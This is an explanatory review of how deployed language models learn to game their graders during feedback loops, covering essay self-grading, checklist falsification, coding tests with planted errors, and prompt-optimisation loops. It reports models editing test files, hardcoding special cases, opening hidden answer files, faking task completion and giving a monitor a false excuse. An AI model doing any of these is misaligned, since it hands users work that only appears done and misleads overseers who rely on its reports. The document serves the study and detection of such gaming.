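# Feedback loops during deployment that teach models to game their evaluators

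## How a deployed model can adapt to its evaluator without retraining

Companies increasingly deploy large language models in loops where the model does some work, a person or program scores it, and the model tries again after seeing the score. These loops often improve the work, but they can also lead the model to adapt to the scorer's habits, even when nobody retrains it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells such a loop as part of its service for agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own). According to its developer documentation page *Define outcomes*, the customer states a task, such as building a spreadsheet that values the retailer Costco, and attaches a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the result. The agent produces a draft. A second model, the grader, checks the draft against each criterion and returns an explanation of which ones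 passed and which failed. The agent then revises the draft, and the loop repeats until the grader finds the rubric satisfied or the rounds run out. The default limit is three rounds and the maximum is twenty.

One criterion in the sample rubric is that the risk-free interest rate and two other market inputs "are sourced or justified". If the grader fails a draft on this criterion, the agent could look up a better figure, or it could keep the old figure and add a confident sentence justifying it. Either change might turn the fail into a pass, but only the better figure improves the valuation.

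A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any given input. Its context is the input it has when it produces an output, including instructions, earlier drafts and feedback. In the Costco example, the weights never change, and the third draft differs from the first because the context differs. Improvement across attempts through changes in context is called in-context optimisation. The evaluator is whatever produces the score that the loop acts on. In this example it is a grading model, but it can also be a test suite, a user or a market. Its score is called a proxy score because it stands in for the intended objective, which is what the people running the system want. Gaming means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended objective.

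Gaming is also called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which optimisation must make the true objective worse. The broader definition used here also covers the useless sentence of justification, which leaves the valuation no better or worse. Gaming that arises with the weights unchanged is usually called "in-context reward hacking", a term that *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces to papers from 2024.

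A model can game its evaluator just by following feedback, without setting out to cheat. Chen and colleagues give a programming example in which the model writes a correct program that fails two tests in the test suite because the tests themselves are wrong. The feedback loop reports one of these failures, and the model rewrites the program to pass that test. The original program had passed all 16 hidden tests, but the new version fails most of them.

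### Where the adaptation is kept

In the Costco loop, anything the agent has learned about its grader exists only in the current conversation and is lost when it ends. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes this kind of adaptation, which happens during a task, from adaptation between tasks. If a trick for gaming the grader persists after the conversation, it can spoil every later piece of work instead of just one.

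Selection among samples involves no learning by the model. In the simplest version, best-of-n, the system draws n answers to the same request and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model need not see any score, because selection changes only which of its answers is returned. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that preferring high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes. If the operators then tune the selection rule on past scores, the tuned rule carries the adaptation into later requests.

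Persistent text is a prompt, a memory or a set of examples that the system revises and reuses on later inputs. In a production system that Wahi describes, revising a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual job, did not change. Agents can now revise such text with little human involvement. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a process called dreaming, which refines stored memory between sessions and pools what several agents have learned. People can read persistent text, compare versions and roll back a bad one, which is an advantage over weights. But they cannot tell from reading a new line in a prompt how the model will behave across thousands of different inputs.

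Finally, developers can put the adaptation into the weights by retraining the model between releases. Unlike the other cases in this section, this involves retraining, but the signal comes from deployment and the interval between releases has become short. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a code editor company, turns users' reactions into rewards and ships a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt containing an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts were never penalized.

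Wahi argues against any general ranking of these by danger, including one that puts weights at the top because training can change the most. The danger depends on whether the model can reach the behaviour that the evaluator overrates, and a one-line instruction can sometimes lead it to an exploit that it would never find in a long training run.

### What is on the other side of the loop

Wherever the adaptation occurs, something may or may not react to it. Three cases need separate names because the mathematics in later sections applies differently to each.

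In a fixed-evaluator loop, only the model's side adapts. For example, *JET* (2026) builds a judge program, freezes its code, parameters and calibration, and then lets agent programs evolve against it.

In a responsive-environment loop, the model's actions change its users or surroundings. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a recommendation system that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it.

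In a repaired-evaluator loop, the evaluator changes in response to the model. Cursor's engineers found the broken commands and began counting them as failures, and Composer then trained against the corrected reward. Developers can also repair the evaluator routinely. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the developers use the current model's responses to retrain the component that writes grading rubrics, because they found that continuing to train it on an older model's responses could make it worse.

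The responsive-environment and repaired-evaluator loops are performative, unlike the fixed-evaluator loop. In *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe this dependence with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear when a system with settings θ is deployed. For a language model, θ has to include everything that determines the deployed system's behaviour, such as its prompt, memory and selection rule as well as its weights.

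We can apply this to a scoring loop by treating the incoming tasks, together with the score each possible answer would receive, as the data. When users react to the model, the tasks and the users' ratings shift, so D(θ) depends on θ. When engineers repair the evaluator because of what the model did this month, the same answer may earn a different score next month. Wang and colleagues point out that, in training, improving the evaluator changes the environment the model has to navigate. If the evaluator and the supply of tasks are fixed, a given answer to a given task earns the same score regardless of which models were deployed before, so D(θ) is constant. The sensitivity ε, the most that D(θ) can move per unit of change in θ, is then zero, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this recovers the ordinary static setting.

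A feedback loop with a fixed evaluator simply optimises a flawed measure. To analyse it, one needs to know where the measure is wrong and whether the search will reach those errors. A theory of equilibrium between two adapting sides doesn't help, because the evaluator doesn't adapt.

An evaluator is fixed only if it always gives the same answer the same score, which frozen weights do not guarantee. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that when a judge had earlier drafts in its context, its scores drifted away from human ratings, while an identical judge that saw one essay at a time stayed close to them. Similarly, Anthropic runs its grader in a separate context window so that the agent's implementation choices don't influence it.

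The other qualification is that a loop with a fixed evaluator has a static target but not necessarily static training data, because the system may generate that data itself. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, treat self-evolving language models as performative because the current model influences which responses enter its next round of training. In their example, a router, which assigns requests to models, determines which responses the system samples and therefore what the router learns from. On this view, a loop can be performative even when the scoring rule never changes.

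Performativity and gaming are also separate, although the examples often combine them. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) caution against treating the field as a new name for Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a navigation app sends everyone down the fastest road, the road clogs and the forecast fails, even though no driver has manipulated anything. Conversely, a program that stores the answers to a fixed list of tests games them without any performativity.

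A single product may contain all three loops running at different speeds. Within one afternoon, the Costco agent revises its work against the customer's original rubric. Over several weeks, the customer may notice the padded justifications and tighten the rubric. Over a longer period, the analysts who use the spreadsheets may change what they ask for because of what they have come to expect. An analysis based on one afternoon may therefore not hold over a quarter.

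### The operational sign of gaming

Nobody observes the intended objective directly, so in practice the evidence for gaming comes from comparing two scores. The proxy score, S(t), is the score the model receives from its evaluator after t rounds. The held-out score, Q(t), is quality as measured by something the loop never used to choose anything, such as a protected set of tests or a panel of human raters. The sign of gaming is that S rises while Q falls or stalls. Wahi requires quality to fall, while Pan and colleagues also count stagnation. The example of the prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary supports the broader definition.

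A small artificial example from Wahi makes the pattern exact. A model has five possible outputs. The best is worth 0.90, scores 0.80, and turns up in 16% of draws. A nearly worthless one is worth 0.10, scores a perfect 1.00, and turns up once in 200 draws. The system uses best-of-n. If F(i) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output i, and F(i−1) the same probability for the output ranked just below it, then output i wins with probability F(i)ⁿ − F(i−1)ⁿ. Applying the formula to all five outputs gives these averages:

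| Samples drawn (n) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without any change to the model, choosing the sample with the highest proxy score from up to eight improves the work, as intended. By a hundred samples, the chosen work is slightly worse than a single unselected sample, though its proxy score is three times as high.

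Gaming is easy to miss while quality is still improving. One of the five outputs has a true value of 0.40 but scores 0.92. The system returns it 3.5% of the time with one sample and 24% of the time with eight. Part of the rise in score over that range is already due to gaming, but true value rises too, so comparing the two trends doesn't reveal the problem.

An exploit that is present from the start is even harder to detect, because the proxy score and true quality may not drift apart over time. Wahi also considers a scorer that gives 0.90 to a worthless output that makes up half of all first drafts. A single draw then has an average proxy score of 0.75 and an average true value of 0.31. If the system keeps producing drafts this way, both measurements stay flat. Comparing their levels would catch this case, but only if they share a scale. Otherwise, a gap may be harmless. A proxy that adds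 the same constant to every score is always higher than true quality but still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

The sign also does not identify a cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, argues that each proposed mechanism of proxy failure needs its own evidence, beyond the symptom. The best current measurements illustrate this difficulty. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite that checks features individually and a hidden suite that checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test would need both in one query. The reward hacking gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. Every model tested came close to a perfect visible score, but the hidden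 scores varied widely, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

A positive gap does not seem enough to show gaming, although Zhao and colleagues treat it as such because the written specification already demands everything in the hidden tests. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes, the gap measures a difference in test outcomes and does not directly show that an agent hardcoded answers or tampered with tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of them were trying to build the whole program but could not make the parts work together. The evidence of gaming is much stronger in other cases, such as an agent that was asked for a compiler and produced 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs.

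## Gaming a fixed grader within one conversation

The simplest setting for studying gaming is a single conversation in which a model attempts one task several times and nobody retrains the model or repairs the evaluator. Researchers have tested this with essays, checklists and computer programs, and found gaming in all three. Their results conflict on whether more capable models game the evaluator more often or less often.

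### Essays graded by their own author

In July 2024 Pan and colleagues took 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications and had a model both judge and rewrite them. As judge, the model scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, and wrote advice. As author, the same model rewrote the essay using the scores and advice. Five rounds of this produced six versions of each essay, counting the original. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded.

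For the held-out score, three human raters graded each version against the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores for the original essays roughly matched the raters'. The judge's scores then climbed well above the raters', and in the last round the raters' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar, but on the other three criteria the raters' scores stopped improving after one round or later fell.

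Pan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 inflated its scores because it rates polished machine prose more highly than people do. They had the same model score the same essays with the same rubric, but one at a time, without the earlier drafts and advice, and without returning the scores to the author. The scores from this offline judge, as they call it, stayed close to the human ones. A general preference for machine prose would have inflated those scores too, so the inflation must have come from the conversation in the original judge's context.

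The researchers suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and so drift together towards essays that both overrate. That explanation doesn't fit well with their own control, because a blind spot in the weights should have affected the offline judge as well. It seems more likely that the judge began to score drafts differently after seeing earlier drafts and its own advice about them. If so, part of the gap came from this change in grading and would have appeared even if nothing in the essays exploited GPT-3.5.

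The effect of shared context only partly supports this reading. The researchers let each role see either one or three previous rounds. When both roles saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because each mismatched pair had more of it than the pair that saw one round each. Letting the judge see previous rounds isn't enough to explain it either, since the judge saw at least one in every setting. Whether the two roles have matching contexts seems to matter, although with 23 essays per setting, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap in the mismatched pairs.

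Much newer models still show gains from revision that depend heavily on which model is judging. *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well models generate text of graded plausibility, compared single attempts with iterative refinement for two proprietary generators, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A GPT judge gave its top grade to 28.3% of the outputs from one single-attempt method and 74.8% of those from a refinement method, while a Qwen judge gave its top grade to 51.7% and 48.7%, respectively. This is weaker evidence of gaming than the essay study because no human raters settled the disagreement, and the Qwen judge's scores did show large gains from refinement across all six generators in the study.

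### Reflecting on a low reward

The essay loop led to gaming without any identifiable trick. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which the model has to find a specific exploit. They reused tasks that Denison and colleagues had designed to test whether models trained on mild gaming would go on to worse kinds. In the main task, the model works through a command line and finds a checklist of research tasks, some of them unfinished. It earns a high reward only if it edits the checklist so that the user will think the work is complete.

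After each failed attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections still in context. gpt-4o-mini never found the exploit in 10,000 single attempts without feedback, but it did in 2% of 512 runs when it could reflect. Among the other models tested (gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview), the highest rate was 97%.

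Having more tries does not explain the difference. Zero successes in 10,000 tries means that the true rate for a single attempt is very probably below 0.03%, so ten independent attempts would find the exploit less than 0.3% of the time, and the observed 2% is at least six times that. The feedback and reflections led the model to an exploit it almost never finds without them, so safety tests that sample only a model's first response, even many times, could miss it.

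As McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge, the design has one large limitation. A model can't earn a high reward honestly in these tasks, and the instructions even rule out finishing the checklist late. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can find an exploit under pressure, not how often it would choose one when honest work also earned a high reward. In the most serious task, which required the model to edit the code that computed its own reward, neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini succeeded through reflection alone. After the researchers fine-tuned gpt-4o-mini on successful attempts from reflective runs, it succeeded on rare occasions in two of three training runs, but it never succeeded after training on successful single attempts.

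Newer models show a similar delay before the first exploit, in games they could also win fairly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games and a mock file system in which they hid a file containing the answer. A program records whether the model opens the file, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. In one experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten Wordle games, keeping all earlier games in context. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file. After that, they almost always opened it again.

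Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive, which is stronger than the data support. Chance early choices may make some runs prone to gaming from the start, which would explain both the first exploit and the later ones. A model that has already located the answer also has less searching to do next time. Either way, an operator who inspected only the first few tasks in a long session would have missed much of the gaming. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened the file in this experiment.

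### Tests that contain mistakes

Test suites can contain mistakes, though they look harder to game than essay judges because a program either passes or fails. Chen and colleagues added mistakes deliberately to measure how far models follow them. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected answers of two tests shown to the model. The other visible tests and a larger hidden set stayed correct. After each attempt, the model saw the result of one visible test that its program had failed, and could then revise. It had no access to the test files, so it could change only its own program.

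A correct program fails only the two false tests, so once a model has solved the problem, the next feedback it receives will be wrong. The table shows the percentage of programs that were fully correct.

| Model | First attempt | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
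| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |

Every model ended with a lower score than it started with. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept improving across revisions when the tests were correct, lost about a quarter of its correct solutions. GPT-5 alternated between breaking correct programs to satisfy false tests and repairing them after genuine tests failed. Its score was 71.4% after one revision, 79.7% after two and 73.4% after three, and it kept rising and falling until the end. The quality of GPT-5's final code therefore depends partly on whether the loop stops after an odd or an even number of revisions.

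One transcript shows how the errors can accumulate. The task was to decide whether a number is prime, and the researchers had swapped the expected answers for 0 and 2. The model first rewrote its program so that 2 no longer counted as prime. After the next false test, it added a line making 0 prime, with a comment that this followed the feedback.

Such blatant special cases were rare for most models. More often, the model said it had misread the problem and began solving a different one. Chen and colleagues call this semantic drifting. In most models, it made up 40% to 70% of the gaming they identified. GPT-5 classified the examples, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 47 of the 50 they had classified by hand. A reviewer would find drift harder to spot than a special case, because the revised program looks like a sincere attempt at some problem.

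Training can increase or reduce this behaviour. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning to write programs and revise them using test feedback. Its ordinary performance improved, but the number of gaming revisions rose from 229 to 855. When they added examples with false feedback to the training data, the count fell to 85. Over eight revisions, the resulting model's score on the corrupted problems even rose slightly, from 47.7% to 50.5%, though it lost about half a point on a separate benchmark with correct tests. The same change helped R1-Distill 8B much less, reducing the count from 196 to 119, still above the 61 found before any training.

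The models' revisions count as gaming under the broad definition used here, but they look more like misplaced trust in the tests than cheating. Programmers who see a failing test usually assume that the test is right, and the models in this experiment had no way to dispute one.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of that ambiguity. They altered tests from two coding benchmarks so that each contradicted the written specification or another test. In their main experiments, they told the models to follow the specification, to stop and point out any flawed tests, and not to modify the test files. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions. Models could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. On problems drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which a single expected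 value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with a single wrong value, it passed only 2.9%.

The methods were sometimes elaborate. To pass two tests that required different error codes, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. Other programs counted how many times a function had been called and returned a different answer the second time. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly just edited the tests. Claude Opus 4.1 once defended an incorrect change as "backward compatibility", and Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the excuse.

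Zhong and colleagues also measured the effect of allowing repeated submissions. Averaged over all models, it raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating therefore occurred even without repeated submissions. This comparison probably understates the role of feedback, because agents with a command line and readable tests can run those tests privately before submitting.

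Instruction wording mattered far more on the short problems than on the larger software tasks. With loose instructions, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the short tasks with contradictory tests. With strict instructions to stop and report flawed tests, it gamed 1%, and performance on the original problems did not differ significantly. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell less, from above 85% to 33%. On the larger software tasks, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting models leave the loop by submitting a phrase that asked for human help then lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the apparent tendency to cheat in these experiments therefore seems to come from loops that keep requiring another attempt and offer no acceptable way to give up.

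### Whether more capable models game more

The two studies from 2024 found opposite effects of model capability. In the essay loop, GPT-4 gamed less than GPT-3.5. Its judge still gave higher scores than the human raters, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. In the checklist task, more capable models found the exploit more often and after fewer reflections.

Differences between the judges could explain the contrast. Pan and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in both roles, so the better author also faced a better judge, which may have made fewer mistakes. In the checklist task, the reward was equally easy for every model to game. The essay study did not separate the effects of author and judge, which would require pairing weak authors with strong judges and strong authors with weak ones.

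Another explanation is that the tasks differed in how much a model could gain from honest work. A better writer can raise an essay's score by improving the essay, but no model could complete the checklist honestly, so greater skill could only help it find the exploit. On this account, capability makes honest work more likely to succeed, which reduces the need to game, but it also makes exploits easier to find and carry out, and which effect is stronger depends on the task.

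Several later results fit this account. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps while leaving the exploits in place, and most models gamed the puzzles more often as honest success became less likely. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild whole programs from scratch, and even Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully solve any of its 200 tasks. In one version, models had internet access and were explicitly told not to cheat. A panel of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models, usually for looking up the original source code, and on 1% for GPT-5 mini.

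Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder tasks but found more on easier ones, which seems to contradict the puzzle results. However, all the tasks in their study were impossible, so a task's original difficulty didn't affect whether honest work could pass. It did affect the effort needed to cheat, because an agent may have to understand a large codebase before it can build a shortcut. In the puzzles, greater difficulty reduced the chance of honest success but didn't make the exploit harder.

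In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found the same pattern in a similar coding test. Models had three attempts, received feedback after each, and could withdraw. One unit test was wrong, and a model had to satisfy it along with every correct test to pass, so it still had to solve most of the problem. Average gaming rates were higher on easy problems than on hard ones.

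Their other results suggest that "capability" is too broad a term. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, across eight settings that included sales, customer service and data entry. This training raised gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The increase averaged about 300% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the rise reflects competence, because the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they could reach the exploit. Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

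Developers' choices can also outweigh general ability. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the experiment with swapped answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a larger share of its correct programs than Qwen3 8B, while GPT-5 lost a smaller share than Qwen3 8B. These results don't consistently rise or fall with capability.

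### Rates for more recent models

Roth and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of 2026 models, testing twelve of them on 21 games. The games contained four kinds of exploit: a hidden answer file, a bug in the game's source code, files that let the model read an opponent's instructions, and files that let it rewrite them. The table shows the percentage of three-game runs in which a model used an exploit at least once, and the percentage of games it won when it did not use one.

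| Model | Hidden answer | Source-code bug | Average, four exploits | Honest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 8.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 9.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 9.5 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 20.2 | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 25.9 | 56.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 28.5 | 50.7 |

Honest skill predicts little about how often a model uses exploits. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the average exploit rate and the rate of honest wins is about 0.3, and it drops to about 0.1 without Gemma, the weakest player. A model that rarely uses one exploit may still use another often. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file but exploited the source-code bug in more than a quarter of runs, while Gemini rarely exploited the bug but frequently used the opponent's instructions. The samples are small, with about 25 runs for each source-code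 bug figure. Opening the hidden file counts as gaming even if the model does nothing more, so the figures may include some idle exploration.

Anthropic runs its own tests with impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged gaming. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the discouraging prompt, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%, so an instruction that helps with one model can fail with another. The test conditions were chosen to provoke gaming, so rates should be lower on ordinary requests, most of which have an honest solution.

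Later Claude models have continued to improve on some related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But test results for such models are becoming harder to interpret. The company's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found that the model reasons about being graded at significant rates, and doesn't always put this reasoning into words. Anthropic found less of this awareness in deployment settings, but that may not hold for a loop that returns a score after every draft, because the loop makes grading an explicit part of deployment.

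## Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many systems carry what they learn from one task to the next by saving whichever version of their instructions scored better, so both good and bad changes accumulate.

### The keep-if-better step

In each round of these loops, a model proposes a change to some persistent text, and the system scores the changed version on a small set of tasks and keeps it if the score went up. Prompt optimisers apply this process to a model's instructions, and agent memory systems apply it to stored lessons. Other agents edit their own scaffold, or harness, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around a model.

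*Beneath the Surface* (2026) compares how four systems decide which new versions to keep. A-Evolve keeps a new version only if it scores higher on average than the version it came from, while GEPA, AHE and HyperAgents keep every version they finish evaluating. Keeping every version only postpones the selection. For example, GEPA, a prompt optimiser, returns the version with the best score at the end.

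A single score often determines whether many changes are kept or rejected together. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes this problem in ACE, a method that builds up a playbook of written lessons. ACE adds every rule the model proposes, so the only filter is the later choice between whole versions of the playbook. In one run on spreadsheet tasks, it deployed all 22 rules, including three the researchers had flagged as contaminated. In another, the filter rejected every version and left the playbook empty.

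A score can rise for two reasons even when the work doesn't improve. One is chance error, where a version happens to do well on these particular tasks or this particular run. The other is systematic evaluator error, where the evaluator reliably rewards something nobody wants. Adding tasks averages out chance error but not systematic error, because the evaluator makes the same mistake on the new tasks. Either can produce the operational sign of gaming, a rising proxy score with flat or falling quality, and chance can do so even when nothing in the saved text exploits the evaluator.

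### How much luck can add

*Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) shows how much luck can affect scores. Its control runs scored agents that never changed on 20 office tasks. One agent scored 60% and then 45%, and another scored 55% and then 30%. If the second agent's scores had come in the opposite order, a useless edit made between them would have looked like a 25-point improvement.

Hu and Tang (2026) model this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, a model generates K rewrites of the current instruction (the incumbent). The system scores the rewrites and the incumbent on the same n tasks (the selection set). Under greedy acceptance, the best-scoring rewrite replaces the incumbent if it scores higher.

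A rewrite's measured gain is its accuracy on the selection set of n tasks minus the incumbent's. Tasks that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing. If exactly one version is right on a fraction q of tasks and the true gain is Δ, the variance per task is v = q − Δ². The standard error of the measured gain, its typical distance from the true gain, is √(v/n). With v = 0.1 and 16 tasks, this is √(0.1/16) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2.

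The model assumes that the rewrites' true gains are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Measurement then adds two errors. One is shared by all the rewrites, because they face the same incumbent: if it is unlucky on these tasks, every rewrite looks better. The other is specific to each rewrite and has standard deviation e. On a fresh selection set the shared error averages zero, and the best-scoring rewrite's gain is overstated, on average, by

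(1 − h²) × σ × κ, where σ² = s² + e² and h² = s²/σ².

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains among the rewrites, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The factor κ is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

Suppose four rewrites are equally good, so s and h² are both zero. If their errors are independent, e is the full 7.9 points, and the overstatement is 1.03 × 7.9, or about 8 points. Even if the rewrites are no better than the incumbent, the highest-scoring one will appear to gain about 8 points.

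Rewrites of one instruction tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which reduces the overstatement. In the experiments, the error specific to each rewrite accounted for roughly 44% to 60% of the variance, so the overstatement in this example would be closer to 6 points. Real differences between the rewrites reduce it further. If s is 7 points, a common value in the experiments, and e is 5.6, the overstatement falls to about 3.6 points.

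Acceptance adds a further bias because the loop discards rewrites that scored badly by chance. If a rewrite is really 8 points worse than the incumbent and the test has a standard error of 8 points, greedy acceptance adopts it about one time in six. When it does, the rewrite appears to gain about 4 points on average, which overstates its true effect by 12. Economists call this kind of effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

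### What happened in complete runs

Hu and Tang tested these ideas in a study whose hypotheses they pre-registered. Two small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round and the same selection set throughout. The models classified questions by the kind of answer they seek (TREC), identified what bank customers want (Banking77) and solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang then measured real accuracy on 600 tasks the loop had never used.

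The table shows averages over eight runs with greedy acceptance, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final score on the selection set minus real accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 tasks | Excess, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks | Excess, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
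| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy stayed about the same.

The larger selection set made the scores much more accurate everywhere, but it clearly improved the work only on TREC. Accurate scores help only if the loop has good rewrites to choose from, and these were rare. In separate runs, Hu and Tang measured the real effect of every rewrite, including the rejected ones. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered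 performance by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites changed these figures little.

A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from a competent instruction. Across the four planned runs on each dataset, loops with 16 tasks showed average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

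The overstatement formula applies only to the first round, before the loop has selected anything on these tasks. For changes adopted in that round with 16 tasks, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and Hu and Tang observed 9.1, though the prediction was off by several points in individual settings. For changes that replaced an incumbent the loop had already selected, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points, but the observed figure was 5.2.

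Hu and Tang suggest an explanation they call lock-in. When the tasks are reused, an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score. A challenger has to beat that score, which may keep out good rewrites as well as bad ones. Drawing new tasks every round removes this barrier, but in a small exploratory comparison, the loop with new tasks adopted twice as many changes and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3 when it reused the tasks.

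### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares greedy acceptance to a researcher who runs many tests on one small dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. Its alternative, also called PACE, treats each decision as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and considers only tasks that either the current version or the new version gets right, but not both. Each win for the new version multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE adopts the change if the wealth reaches 20. If the new version is no better than the current one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

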